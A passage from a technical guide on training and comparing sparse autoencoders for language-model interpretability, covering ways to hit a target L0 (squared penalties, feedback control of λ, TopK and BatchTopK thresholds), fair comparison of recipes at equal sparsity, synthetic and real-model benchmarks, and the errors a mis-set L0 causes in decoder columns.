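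Ordinary training has no such noise, so the 5% miss is a better guide to what to expect. But thresholds can lag for other reasons, for example because Adam limits how fast they can change, and a short run may end before they catch up.

There is also an ambiguity in how to apply the formula. Rajamanoharan and colleagues write it for a single input. Averaged over many inputs, it becomes

λ (mean L0/T − 1)² + λ Var(L0)/T²

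The second term penalises differences in L0 between inputs. If half the inputs use 32 latents and half use 96, the mean equals the target of 64, but the penalty is still 0.25λ. At λ = 1 that is a quarter of the data's mean squared norm. Code that averages L0 over the batch before squaring has no such term, so L0 can vary freely between inputs.

Three things in the logs point to trouble:

- If L0 is level but a few percent above T, λ is too small. Raising λ or lowering T corrects this.
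- If L0 is far from T and still moving when the learning rate decays, the thresholds are too slow. They need a higher learning rate, a wider bandwidth or a better starting value.
- If the spread of L0 between inputs shrinks steadily, the code is probably squaring the distance for each input.

The penalty can also be too strong at the start of training. With the narrow settings described earlier, about 7,900 latents are active at first, so λ_eff is about 3.8, or 1,400 times λ*. The penalty then far outweighs the reconstruction signal that separates useful latents from useless ones, and all the thresholds rise together. Warming up λ reduces this problem.

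### Adjusting λ by feedback

A squared penalty loses its force as L0 approaches the target, which is why it leaves a gap. A feedback controller avoids the gap by changing λ for as long as L0 is wrong. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use one for L1 and JumpReLU autoencoders. It multiplies the chosen λ by a number m, which starts at 1, and updates m after every batch:

1. Smooth the batch's L0: ℓ̄ ← 0.99 ℓ̄ + 0.01 L0.
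2. Smooth its rate of change: r ← 0.95 r + 0.05 (new ℓ̄ − old ℓ̄).
3. Set the gain g to 0.01 if ℓ̄ is moving towards the target, meaning that (ℓ̄ − T) r is negative. Otherwise set g to 1.
4. Compute the step: Δ = 0.0003 × g × tanh(10 |ℓ̄ − T|/T).
5. Multiply m by 1 + Δ if ℓ̄ is above T, or by 1 − Δ if it is below.
6. Keep m between 0.01 and 100.

The tanh enforces the limit of 0.03% per step mentioned earlier, at which λ needs ln 2/ln 1.0003 ≈ 2,310 steps to double. Near the target it moves more slowly:

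| Distance of L0 from target | Steps to double λ, full gain | With the gain cut |
|---|---|---|
| 30% or more | 2,300 | 231,000 |
| 10% | 3,000 | 303,000 |
| 1% | 23,200 | 2.3 million |

The example run has 120,000 steps, so cutting the gain practically freezes λ.

The cut is meant to limit overshoot. L0 responds slowly to λ because encoder weights or thresholds have to move first. If the response takes 1,000 steps, λ rises by 35% at full gain before the first increase has its full effect. With the relationship measured on GPT-2 Small, that would eventually take L0 23% below the target. Freezing λ once L0 starts to fall gives the earlier increases time to act. If L0 still passes the target, it is moving away from it again, so the gain returns to full and λ comes back down.

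The safeguard fails when L0 is flat, because random variation between batches then determines the sign of r, and the gain is at full strength about half the time. As a result, λ keeps rising with no visible effect, and m reaches its ceiling of 100 after about 31,000 steps. By the time the thresholds respond, λ is far too high. Control engineers call this windup. It is a real risk with narrow bandwidths, given the earlier report of a run in which L0 barely fell for a billion tokens, or about 244,000 steps at the example's batch size.

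Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's other settings make windup less likely. For JumpReLU, they use a wide window and start the thresholds near their final values, and for L1 they switch the controller on only after λ has warmed up. They trained autoencoders at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five seeds each. At L0 values of 20 and 25, the JumpReLU latents detected the known features almost exactly as well as those of BatchTopK, which has no λ to adjust. Adjusting λ during training therefore did no obvious harm, though a comparison with fixed λ at the same L0 would test this more directly.

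In such a run, the controller sets the final λ, which depends on the starting λ, the delay in L0's response and the noise. The learning rate also falls to zero over the last third of their runs, so L0 hardly responds to λ by the end, but the controller keeps adjusting λ. If L0 stayed 1% too high through the last 40,000 steps of the example run, with the gain at full strength half the time, λ would rise by a factor of 1.8 with almost no effect on the autoencoder.

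A simple remedy is to freeze m when the learning rate starts to decay and accept a small drift in L0. To reuse the coefficient in other runs, one can average it over the last few thousand steps before the decay and confirm the value with a run at fixed λ. Signs of a badly tuned controller are m stuck at 0.01 or 100, L0 repeatedly swinging around the target, and m still trending when the decay begins.

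### Fixing k and ranking by contribution

TopK and BatchTopK reach their k without any λ, provided enough pre-activations are positive. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that selecting the largest pre-activations requires a partial sort, so a training step takes more compute than with JumpReLU. For their TopK runs, they used an approximate selection that was much faster and gave similar results.

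When decoder lengths are free, TopK should rank latents by the product f_i‖d_i‖, for the reason given in the section on unit-length columns. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) does this in 256 TopK autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta. The autoencoders select the k latents with the largest products and pass on their unweighted activations f_i.

With this ranking, there is no need to renormalise the columns after each step or project their gradients. He et al. conjecture that projecting the gradients also makes training less efficient by adding noise to Adam's momentum. Baker and Li found no sign of this in a TopK autoencoder without a penalty, where switching off the projection changed none of their four measures detectably, with 13 seeds in each group. The projection did matter with a penalty on squared activations, which fits the earlier explanation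 that a penalty creates a persistent pull on column length. For plain TopK, the reason to rank by products is that it simplifies training.

### Lowering k during training

A small k early in training can leave many latents without a gradient. In the example run with k = 64, each latent is selected only 16 times per batch on average. He et al. saw some latents stay inactive until halfway through training when k was fixed. They therefore start with k equal to the dimension of the activations, 4,096, and lower it gradually to 50 over the first 10% of steps. They report smoother convergence and more even use of the latents. Dead latents were rarely a problem, so they use no extra loss for them. Lowering k during training goes back to *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, which did so over half of training.

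In the example run, the same schedule would take k from 2,304 to 64 over 12,000 steps. At the start, each latent would be active on an average of 576 inputs per batch. If k falls linearly, it stays above 128 for the first 11,657 steps, then falls from 128 to 64 in the last 343. If k instead falls geometrically, by the same percentage at each step, every halving takes about 2,300 steps. This gives the latents more time to adapt near the end, where a linear decline reduces k fastest in relative terms, although nobody appears to have compared linear and geometric declines in a sparse autoencoder.

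*SoftSAE* (2026), the most recent test of a falling k, replaces the hard selection with a smooth approximation during training. It lowers the target k and sharpens the selection as training proceeds. Removing this annealing made reconstruction slightly worse, and *SoftSAE* describes the benefit as modest but consistent. Because the schedule changes k and the sharpness together, the result does not show what lowering k alone would do for an ordinary TopK autoencoder.

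The main alternative is AuxK, an extra loss Gao and colleagues use to train dead latents on the remaining error. At each step it applies only to the k_aux dead latents with the largest pre-activations. They set k_aux to a power of two near half the activation dimension, which would be 1,024 in the example run, and give the loss a weight of 1/32. In their experience, training is not very sensitive to either value, and almost no latents are dead at the end of training. AuxK does not always prevent dead latents at very low k, however. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used it with BatchTopK and still saw dead latents increase at an L0 of 15. These latents activated occasionally, but far too rarely to count as live, which suggested to them that training had settled in a poor local minimum.

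When training to a fixed k, the main warning sign is that many latents stay dead after k reaches its final value. The remedies are lowering k more slowly, adding the AuxK loss, or using a larger k.

### Giving BatchTopK a fixed threshold

A trained BatchTopK autoencoder needs a fixed threshold θ to run on a single input. Bussmann and colleagues set θ to the average, over several batches, of the smallest activation that the batch selection keeps.

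*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) estimates θ from statistics collected during training, which avoids a separate pass over the data. SAELens automatically saves BatchTopK models as JumpReLU models. He et al. similarly convert their TopK autoencoders, using a threshold that leaves an average of k latents active per input instead of exactly k. If training ranked latents by f_i‖d_i‖, the threshold applies to that product. After conversion to unit-norm decoder columns, the product equals the activation, so all latents can share one θ.

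The batches used to estimate θ should be as large and as well mixed as those used in training. With one input per batch, for instance, θ would be the average of each input's k-th largest activation, which does not generally leave k latents active on average. A more direct method is to pool the pre-activations from many inputs and choose the θ that a fraction k/m of them exceed, which is 0.39% in the example run. Either estimate should be checked by measuring L0 on fresh data. If L0 is off target, θ can be adjusted without retraining.

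The check is worthwhile because L0 does drift. *SoftSAE* lists BatchTopK models with a measured L0 of 152.8 at k = 140, 274.3 at k = 260 and 19.5 at k = 20. The fixed threshold is probably the cause, since batch selection would hold the average at k. L0 can also drift on new kinds of text. He and colleagues trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens, and L0 rose from 50 to 55 on documents of 8,192 tokens. A θ close to zero can mean a different fault, in which some batches had fewer than k positive pre-activations per input and the smallest activation kept was therefore an arbitrary tiny value.

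### Choosing a method

The table compares the methods on control, cost and the freedom they leave for L0 to differ between inputs.

| | L0 reached | Cost of reaching it | L0 between inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep over λ | Within a few percent after interpolation | About three runs | Varies freely |
| Squared target | 5% high in Baker and Li's noise-free runs | One run, perhaps a second to correct the gap | Varies freely only if the code averages before squaring |
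| Feedback on λ | No built-in gap, but depends on L0 responding | One run, and several controller constants | Varies freely |
| TopK | Exactly k | One run, with a partial sort at each step | Fixed |
| BatchTopK | k in training, 3% below to 9% above in *SoftSAE*'s figures | One run, with a larger sort, and a pass to set θ | Varies freely |

Letting the number of active latents vary between inputs can improve reconstruction considerably. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK used a single latent on some inputs and more than 80 on others. Many of the lowest counts came from the token that marks the beginning of a text, so a training recipe that excludes this token gains less from the variation. In Baker and Li's noise-free runs with k = 256, BatchTopK explained 95% of the variance and TopK explained 90%.

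BatchTopK is less flexible than JumpReLU in one respect, because all its latents share a threshold that no gradient can adjust. *Sparse but Wrong* finds that BatchTopK's threshold is much higher than JumpReLU's and falls as L0 rises. JumpReLU's thresholds rise with L0 and also vary more between latents. The paper suggests that adjusting each latent's threshold separately is one reason JumpReLU performs better at high L0.

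For a single autoencoder at a known L0, BatchTopK is the easiest choice, with θ set on a large sample and L0 checked afterwards. A researcher who wants a separate threshold for each latent can use JumpReLU with feedback, provided that L0 responds to λ within a few hundred steps. The squared target is simpler to program and is adequate when a 5% error is acceptable. A study that plots a frontier needs several values of L0, so it can sweep over λ without hitting an exact L0 in any run.

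## Comparing recipes at equal sparsity

A new warmup, norm rule or penalty nearly always changes L0 along with the reconstruction error, so a single run of each recipe rarely shows which one is better. A fair comparison needs several runs of each recipe, over overlapping ranges of L0.

### Why the training loss cannot rank a sweep

As the first section showed, the loss rises with λ even when the code stays the same. Ranking a sweep by training loss therefore puts the smallest λ first, regardless of dictionary quality. The runs below are the four-layer model's residual-stream runs from Anthropic's April 2024 table, part of which appeared in the section on scaling the data.

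| λ | L0 | L1 | λ × L1 | Normalised error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6 | 30.4 | 61 | 0.095 | 95.7% |
| 5 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 96 | 0.163 | 90.4% |
| 10 | 8.7 | 12.5 | 125 | 0.255 | 83.9% |

From the first row to the last, L1 falls by more than half, yet the penalty doubles because λ grows fivefold.

Losses are comparable when both runs use the same penalty and end at the same λ. This holds for a 5% warmup and a whole-run warmup that both end at λ = 5, and for unit-norm decoder columns and the norm-weighted penalty, but not for L1 and tanh penalties. Even when losses are comparable, little can be inferred about L0 from them, because the L1 loss does not include L0.

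The loss can also reveal unfinished runs. If two runs are trained at λ = 5 and λ = 10 and their losses are compared at both values, each run should have the lower loss at the λ it was trained with. If one run has the lower loss at both values, the other stopped short of its best solution, which is plausible after a long warmup.

### Reading the frontier

In the table, each halving of L0 adds about 0.05 to the normalised error, so the frontier is nearly straight when L0 is on a logarithmic axis. This makes it easy to compare runs with different L0 by interpolation. Suppose a new recipe at λ = 5 gives an L0 of 28 and an error of 0.168. Its error is 3% higher than the old run's at the same λ, but its code is sparser. Interpolating between the old runs gives an error of 0.175 at an L0 of 28, so the new recipe has about 4% less error at equal sparsity.

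Deleting the activations raises the language model's loss, and the last column, loss recovered, gives the share of that increase avoided by substituting the reconstruction. A high percentage can still leave a large increase, because deleting the residual stream raises the loss so much. If deletion raised the loss by 8, recovering 90.4% would still leave an increase of 0.77. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use the remaining increase as their main measure and the normalised error as their second. The two can disagree because squared error gives little weight to a direction with small activations, even if the language model depends heavily on it.

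L0 is less stable than squared error or L1. In the case mentioned earlier, Anthropic halved the number of latents and trained for twice as long, and L0 fell by 30% while squared error and L1 changed by less than 1%. On the frontier above, a drop in L0 from 33 to 23 at constant error would look like a 13% reduction in error at equal sparsity.

Very weak activations could explain such a jump. The run at λ = 5 has 33 active latents with an average activation of 0.58. If ten of them had activations averaging below 0.02, losing those ten would change L1 by less than 1%. Recounting L0 without such weak activations would show whether this has happened.

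Weak activations inflate the L0 of L1 autoencoders, which complicates comparisons with JumpReLU and TopK. A useful control is to set the trained L1 autoencoder's activations below a small threshold to zero and plot it again. Any part of the gap that this closes was due to thresholding rather than a better dictionary.

### A procedure for testing one change

To test a change of schedule or norm rule on the example run:

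1. Keep the activations, their scaling, the number of latents, the batch size and the number of tokens the same for both recipes.
2. Train each recipe at five values of λ or k, spaced so that L0 runs from about 15 to 150 in equal ratios.
3. Give both recipes the same amount of tuning. If the new one gets its own learning rate, search for a learning rate for the old one too.
4. Measure L0, normalised error and the language model's added loss on text that neither recipe trained on. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, about 2.1 million tokens, and exclude the special tokens.
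5. Interpolate both frontiers to the same L0 and compare the errors there.
6. Repeat the middle value of λ with two more seeds for each recipe. A gap smaller than the spread between seeds is not a finding.
7. Report dead latents and very frequently active latents for every run, since neither shows on the frontier.

This takes 14 runs, or about 6.9 billion tokens. Repeating every value of λ with three seeds would take 30 runs and 14.7 billion tokens. A pilot with fewer tokens takes less compute but is risky for comparing schedules, for the reason given in the section on warmup.

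### From L1 to Gated, TopK and JumpReLU

Several groups reported in 2024 that their methods had a better frontier than L1, mainly because they avoided shrinkage. Anthropic tested two of these claims in June 2024. Gated and TopK autoencoders clearly beat its L1 autoencoders on L0 and squared error, and performed about as well as each other.

Anthropic spent less effort tuning the new methods than L1 and left out the AuxK loss for TopK. Both choices favour L1, which makes the new methods' improvement over it more convincing. The improvement does not seem to depend on the norm rule, since it appeared both in Gated autoencoders, which had free decoder lengths, and in TopK autoencoders, whose decoder lengths were constrained.

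The evidence on interpretability is weaker. In the blind rating described in the section on shrinkage, raters scored how consistent and how complex each latent's activating text was. They did not see the weakest activations, where the methods differ most, because the pattern there would have revealed the method. Anthropic also had a language model write an explanation of each latent and predict its activations from that explanation, for 200 to 250 latents in each of four runs. Gated at λ = 5 and TopK with k = 20 scored as well as L1 at λ = 10, which had a lower L0 and a much higher error. Anthropic cautions that the new methods' activations may be easier to predict because fewer of them are weak.

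Rajamanoharan and colleagues then compared JumpReLU with Gated and TopK in the Gemma 2 9B experiment described earlier, on the residual stream, MLP output and attention output of layers 9, 20 and 31. At equal L0, JumpReLU consistently beat Gated and was at least as good as TopK, often slightly better. They call this a "mild improvement" over existing methods. The experiment did not include an ordinary L1 baseline, so it adds to the earlier comparisons with L1 without repeating them.

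Five people also rated 405 latents from 81 of these autoencoders, chosen to have an L0 near 20, 75 or 150. They answered yes, maybe or no to whether each latent had mostly a single meaning. The three methods received similar ratings, but with 135 latents per method, the comparison could easily miss a difference of less than about 12 percentage points in the share of yes answers.

In an automated test on 1,000 latents from each of 154 autoencoders, JumpReLU scored slightly higher than Gated. The test pooled autoencoders with very different L0 values, so it did not compare the two at equal sparsity. Latents from a randomly initialised autoencoder scored far worse but still clearly above zero, so part of every score reflects how predictable the text is.

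### Very frequently active latents

JumpReLU and TopK both produced more latents active on over 10% of tokens than Gated did. At a cut-off of 1%, Gated had about as many as JumpReLU, and considerably more when L0 was high. Anthropic's counts, given earlier, depend on the cut-off in a similar way.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that these latents made up at most 0.06% of the dictionary, or 78 of 131,000. But since each is active on at least 10% of tokens, 78 of them add at least 7.8 to L0, in autoencoders whose L0 is below 100. They also tended to be harder to interpret than other latents, though less so in sparser autoencoders, where they nearly disappeared.

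Frequent latents may even be the source of JumpReLU's advantage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest that penalizing them in the loss could push JumpReLU's frontier back towards Gated's, and that Gated may already be close to the best frontier possible without such latents. A comparison of penalties should therefore plot both the error and the number of frequent latents against L0. If a recipe lowers error only where frequent latents appear, it has reduced one problem but added the problem of frequent latents.

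### Single changes and whole recipes

The appendix to the JumpReLU paper contains several tests that come close to changing one thing at a time:

| Change | Effect on the frontier |
|---|---|
| Adding the AuxK loss to TopK | Slightly better |
| Approximate instead of exact selection in TopK | Similar |
| Subtracting b_dec before encoding | None or slightly better, depending on the site |
| Lower momentum in Adam, for JumpReLU | Slightly better |
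| Freeing the decoder lengths, for JumpReLU | None |

All these effects are small. The large improvements appear in comparisons where the activation function, penalty and treatment of dead latents changed together. For example, moving from Gated to JumpReLU replaces an L1 penalty with an L0 penalty, removes an auxiliary loss and changes how the thresholds are trained.

The comparison of Gated autoencoders under two norm rules is the best available evidence on that question, but the two versions differ in more than the norm rule. The version with the norm-weighted penalty also started its decoder columns at length 0.1, let the auxiliary loss train the decoder, and did not use resampling. The similar frontiers show that the two recipes perform alike overall, but the norm rule may still have a small effect that another difference cancelled.

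Shared settings can also favour one method. All the autoencoders in the Gemma comparison used Adam with no momentum, which had worked slightly better for JumpReLU in an earlier search. If TopK or Gated trains better with some momentum, part of JumpReLU's narrow lead could come from the optimiser.

The same caution applies to Anthropic's April 2024 recipe and, as the section on warmup explained, to every published warmup length.

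### Whether a better frontier means better latents

Nobody knows which features a dictionary trained on a language model should contain, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench, which generates artificial activations from 16,384 known feature directions in 768 dimensions. The features differ greatly in frequency, some tend to occur together, and 10,880 of them form trees in which a feature can be active only if its parent is. On average, 34 features are active per input.

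The autoencoders have 4,096 latents, far fewer than the number of features, to match dictionaries for language models, which are probably also too small. Two scores measure their quality. The first is the mean absolute cosine similarity between decoder columns and true feature directions, matched one to one. The second is the F1 score of each latent as a detector for its closest feature, which is high only if the latent detects most occurrences of the feature with few false alarms.

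They trained five methods on 200 million samples each, at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five seeds per value. JumpReLU, which detected the features about as well as BatchTopK, was also close to it on the first score and on reconstruction. The ranking at the top, however, depended on what was measured:

- Matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time and subtracts each contribution before picking the next, had the best reconstruction but did poorly at recovering features.
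- Matryoshka autoencoders, in which the first 128, 512 and 2,048 latents must each reconstruct the input without the rest, had poor reconstruction but the best scores on features, with an F1 of up to 0.88.

For comparison, linear probes for the same features reached an F1 of 0.97.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also packed the same features into fewer dimensions, which made the features overlap more. Matching pursuit then reconstructed the inputs better but recovered the features worse. It used the overlap between directions to reduce error, which suggests why reconstruction is misleading here. Raising the correlation between features had a similar but milder effect on most methods, improving reconstruction and slightly lowering F1.

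When the size of each feature's activation varied widely, L1 recovered the true directions better than any other method. This was surprising because L1 is generally not a strong method on this benchmark, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do not know why. A frontier plot would not have shown this advantage, because L1's shrinkage hurts reconstruction.

F1 fell for every method in the same test, but part of that fall may come from how the benchmark counts activations. Their sizes follow a normal distribution with a mean between 4 and 5, and negative values become zero. At the largest standard deviation, 10, this makes about a third of the supposed activations zero. The printed definition still counts them as activations to detect, so even a perfect detector would miss them and score an F1 of about 0.8.

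SynthSAEBench is a cleaner comparison of recipes than most. All methods share a learning rate, batch size and number of samples, and an automatic controller brings L1 and JumpReLU to the intended L0. The warmups and auxiliary losses still differ, and only JumpReLU is described as having settings tuned for the synthetic data. The benchmark also assumes that features are fixed directions that add together, which may not hold in real language models.

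### What a wrong L0 does to the decoder columns

Comparing methods at equal L0 does not help if that L0 is wrong. *Sparse but Wrong* shows that when a code has fewer active latents than the data has active features, the correct dictionary no longer has the lowest reconstruction error.

When k is too small, tilting a decoder column away from the correct feature can reduce the reconstruction error. In a simple example, features A and B are perpendicular and have size 1, the decoder bias is zero, and B is present on 20% of the inputs that contain A. With k = 1, a column pointing exactly along A leaves an error of 1 on the inputs that contain both features, or 0.2 averaged over all inputs that contain A. Tilting the column towards B by an angle φ adds an error of sin²φ on the other 80% of these inputs, but lowers the error on the 20% to 1 − sin 2φ. The average is lowest at φ = 13.3°, where it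 is 0.153, about 24% less than for the correct column. With k = 2, the correct columns reconstruct every input exactly, so tilting cannot reduce the error.

*Sparse but Wrong* finds the same behaviour in trained autoencoders. In a model with five features, two of them active on average, an autoencoder that started from the correct solution moved away from it when trained at an L0 of 1.8. Its decoder columns gained positive components of features that tended to occur with their own feature, and negative components of features that tended not to. The paper proves that the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error when L0 is too low.

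In a larger model with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, the trained autoencoder had a squared error of 2.73 at an L0 of 5. An autoencoder with the correct directions, limited to the same L0, had an error of 4.88, so the correct dictionary would look much worse on a frontier plot. An L0 of 5 damaged every column, while an L0 of 18 damaged some but left many correct.

In one experiment on schedules, BatchTopK autoencoders started at an L0 of 20 or 2, moved linearly to the correct value of 11 over 25,000 steps, and trained for another 5,000. Those that started too high learned the correct features, while those that started too low still had many wrong ones at the end. This is a reason to lower k during training and never raise it, and to prefer a λ warmup that lowers L0 to its target. It also means that an early collapse of L0 could do lasting harm even if L0 later recovers, although the experiment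 did not test a penalty.

For a real language model, the right L0 is unknown. *Sparse but Wrong* proposes a rough guide, the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder columns. When L0 is wrong, columns mix features and so share components, which raises the average. In the toy models, the average was lowest at the true L0. For the example run, the average covers 134 million pairs, and random directions in 2,304 dimensions would give 0.017.

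On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the measure rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and a test of how well a few latents can classify text gave its best results near the same point. If the best L0 is about 200, k = 64 in the example run is too low by a factor of three, and many published autoencoders with an L0 below 100 are also too sparse. However, the test may favour a high L0, because its classifier can set its own cut-off for each latent, so a latent that is active too often still classifies almost as well. On Gemma 2 2B, the measure also had a broad minimum, and the paper recommends using it to rule out bad L0 values rather than to find an exact one.

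The true number of active features may not be the best target for a small dictionary either. SynthSAEBench inputs contain 34 active features on average, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose an L0 of 25 for their additional tests because it suited most of the autoencoders, which had enough latents for only a quarter of the features.

### Benchmarks on real language models

*SAEBench* tries to measure usefulness directly, applying eight metrics to hundreds of open autoencoders. It criticises earlier work for relying on proxy metrics of unclear practical relevance. Like SynthSAEBench, it found that Matryoshka autoencoders do well despite their poor reconstruction.

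Small differences on these metrics are hard to trust. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored one Gemma Scope autoencoder five times, changing only the evaluation's random seed. The table gives the smallest difference between two single scores that exceeds this noise with 95% confidence.

| Metric | Mean score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying text with 5 latents, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
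| Classifying text with 1 latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Removing a spurious correlation, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Disabling one classifier without harming others, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Chanin recommends against using the last two metrics because they have worse problems than noise. With 500 latents, both scores fell as training went on. In the synthetic data, a perfect autoencoder scored below 11 of 35 trained ones on the spurious-correlation metric with 10 latents.

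Differences between training seeds add noise to the evaluation. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka autoencoder with three seeds each and computed 34 metrics. The choice of variant had an effect that clearly exceeded chance on only seven of them. Four of these measured reconstruction, two were scores on the 113-dataset classification test with one and five latents, and one measured how well latents separate related properties of the same entity. On several of the other metrics, a different variant came first for each seed, which would happen 38% of the time if the scores were random.

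Chanin is also the lead author of SynthSAEBench and *Sparse but Wrong* and a co-author of *SAEBench*, so these findings are not independent. But others can easily check the repeated-scoring result, since that requires no new training.

Autoencoders trained with different warmups or norm rules will often be at least as similar to each other as those four variants are. The 113-dataset classification test is the best available measure to use alongside the frontier when comparing them. An accuracy difference below 0.008 between single runs counts as a tie, and a larger one still needs to hold across at least three training seeds.
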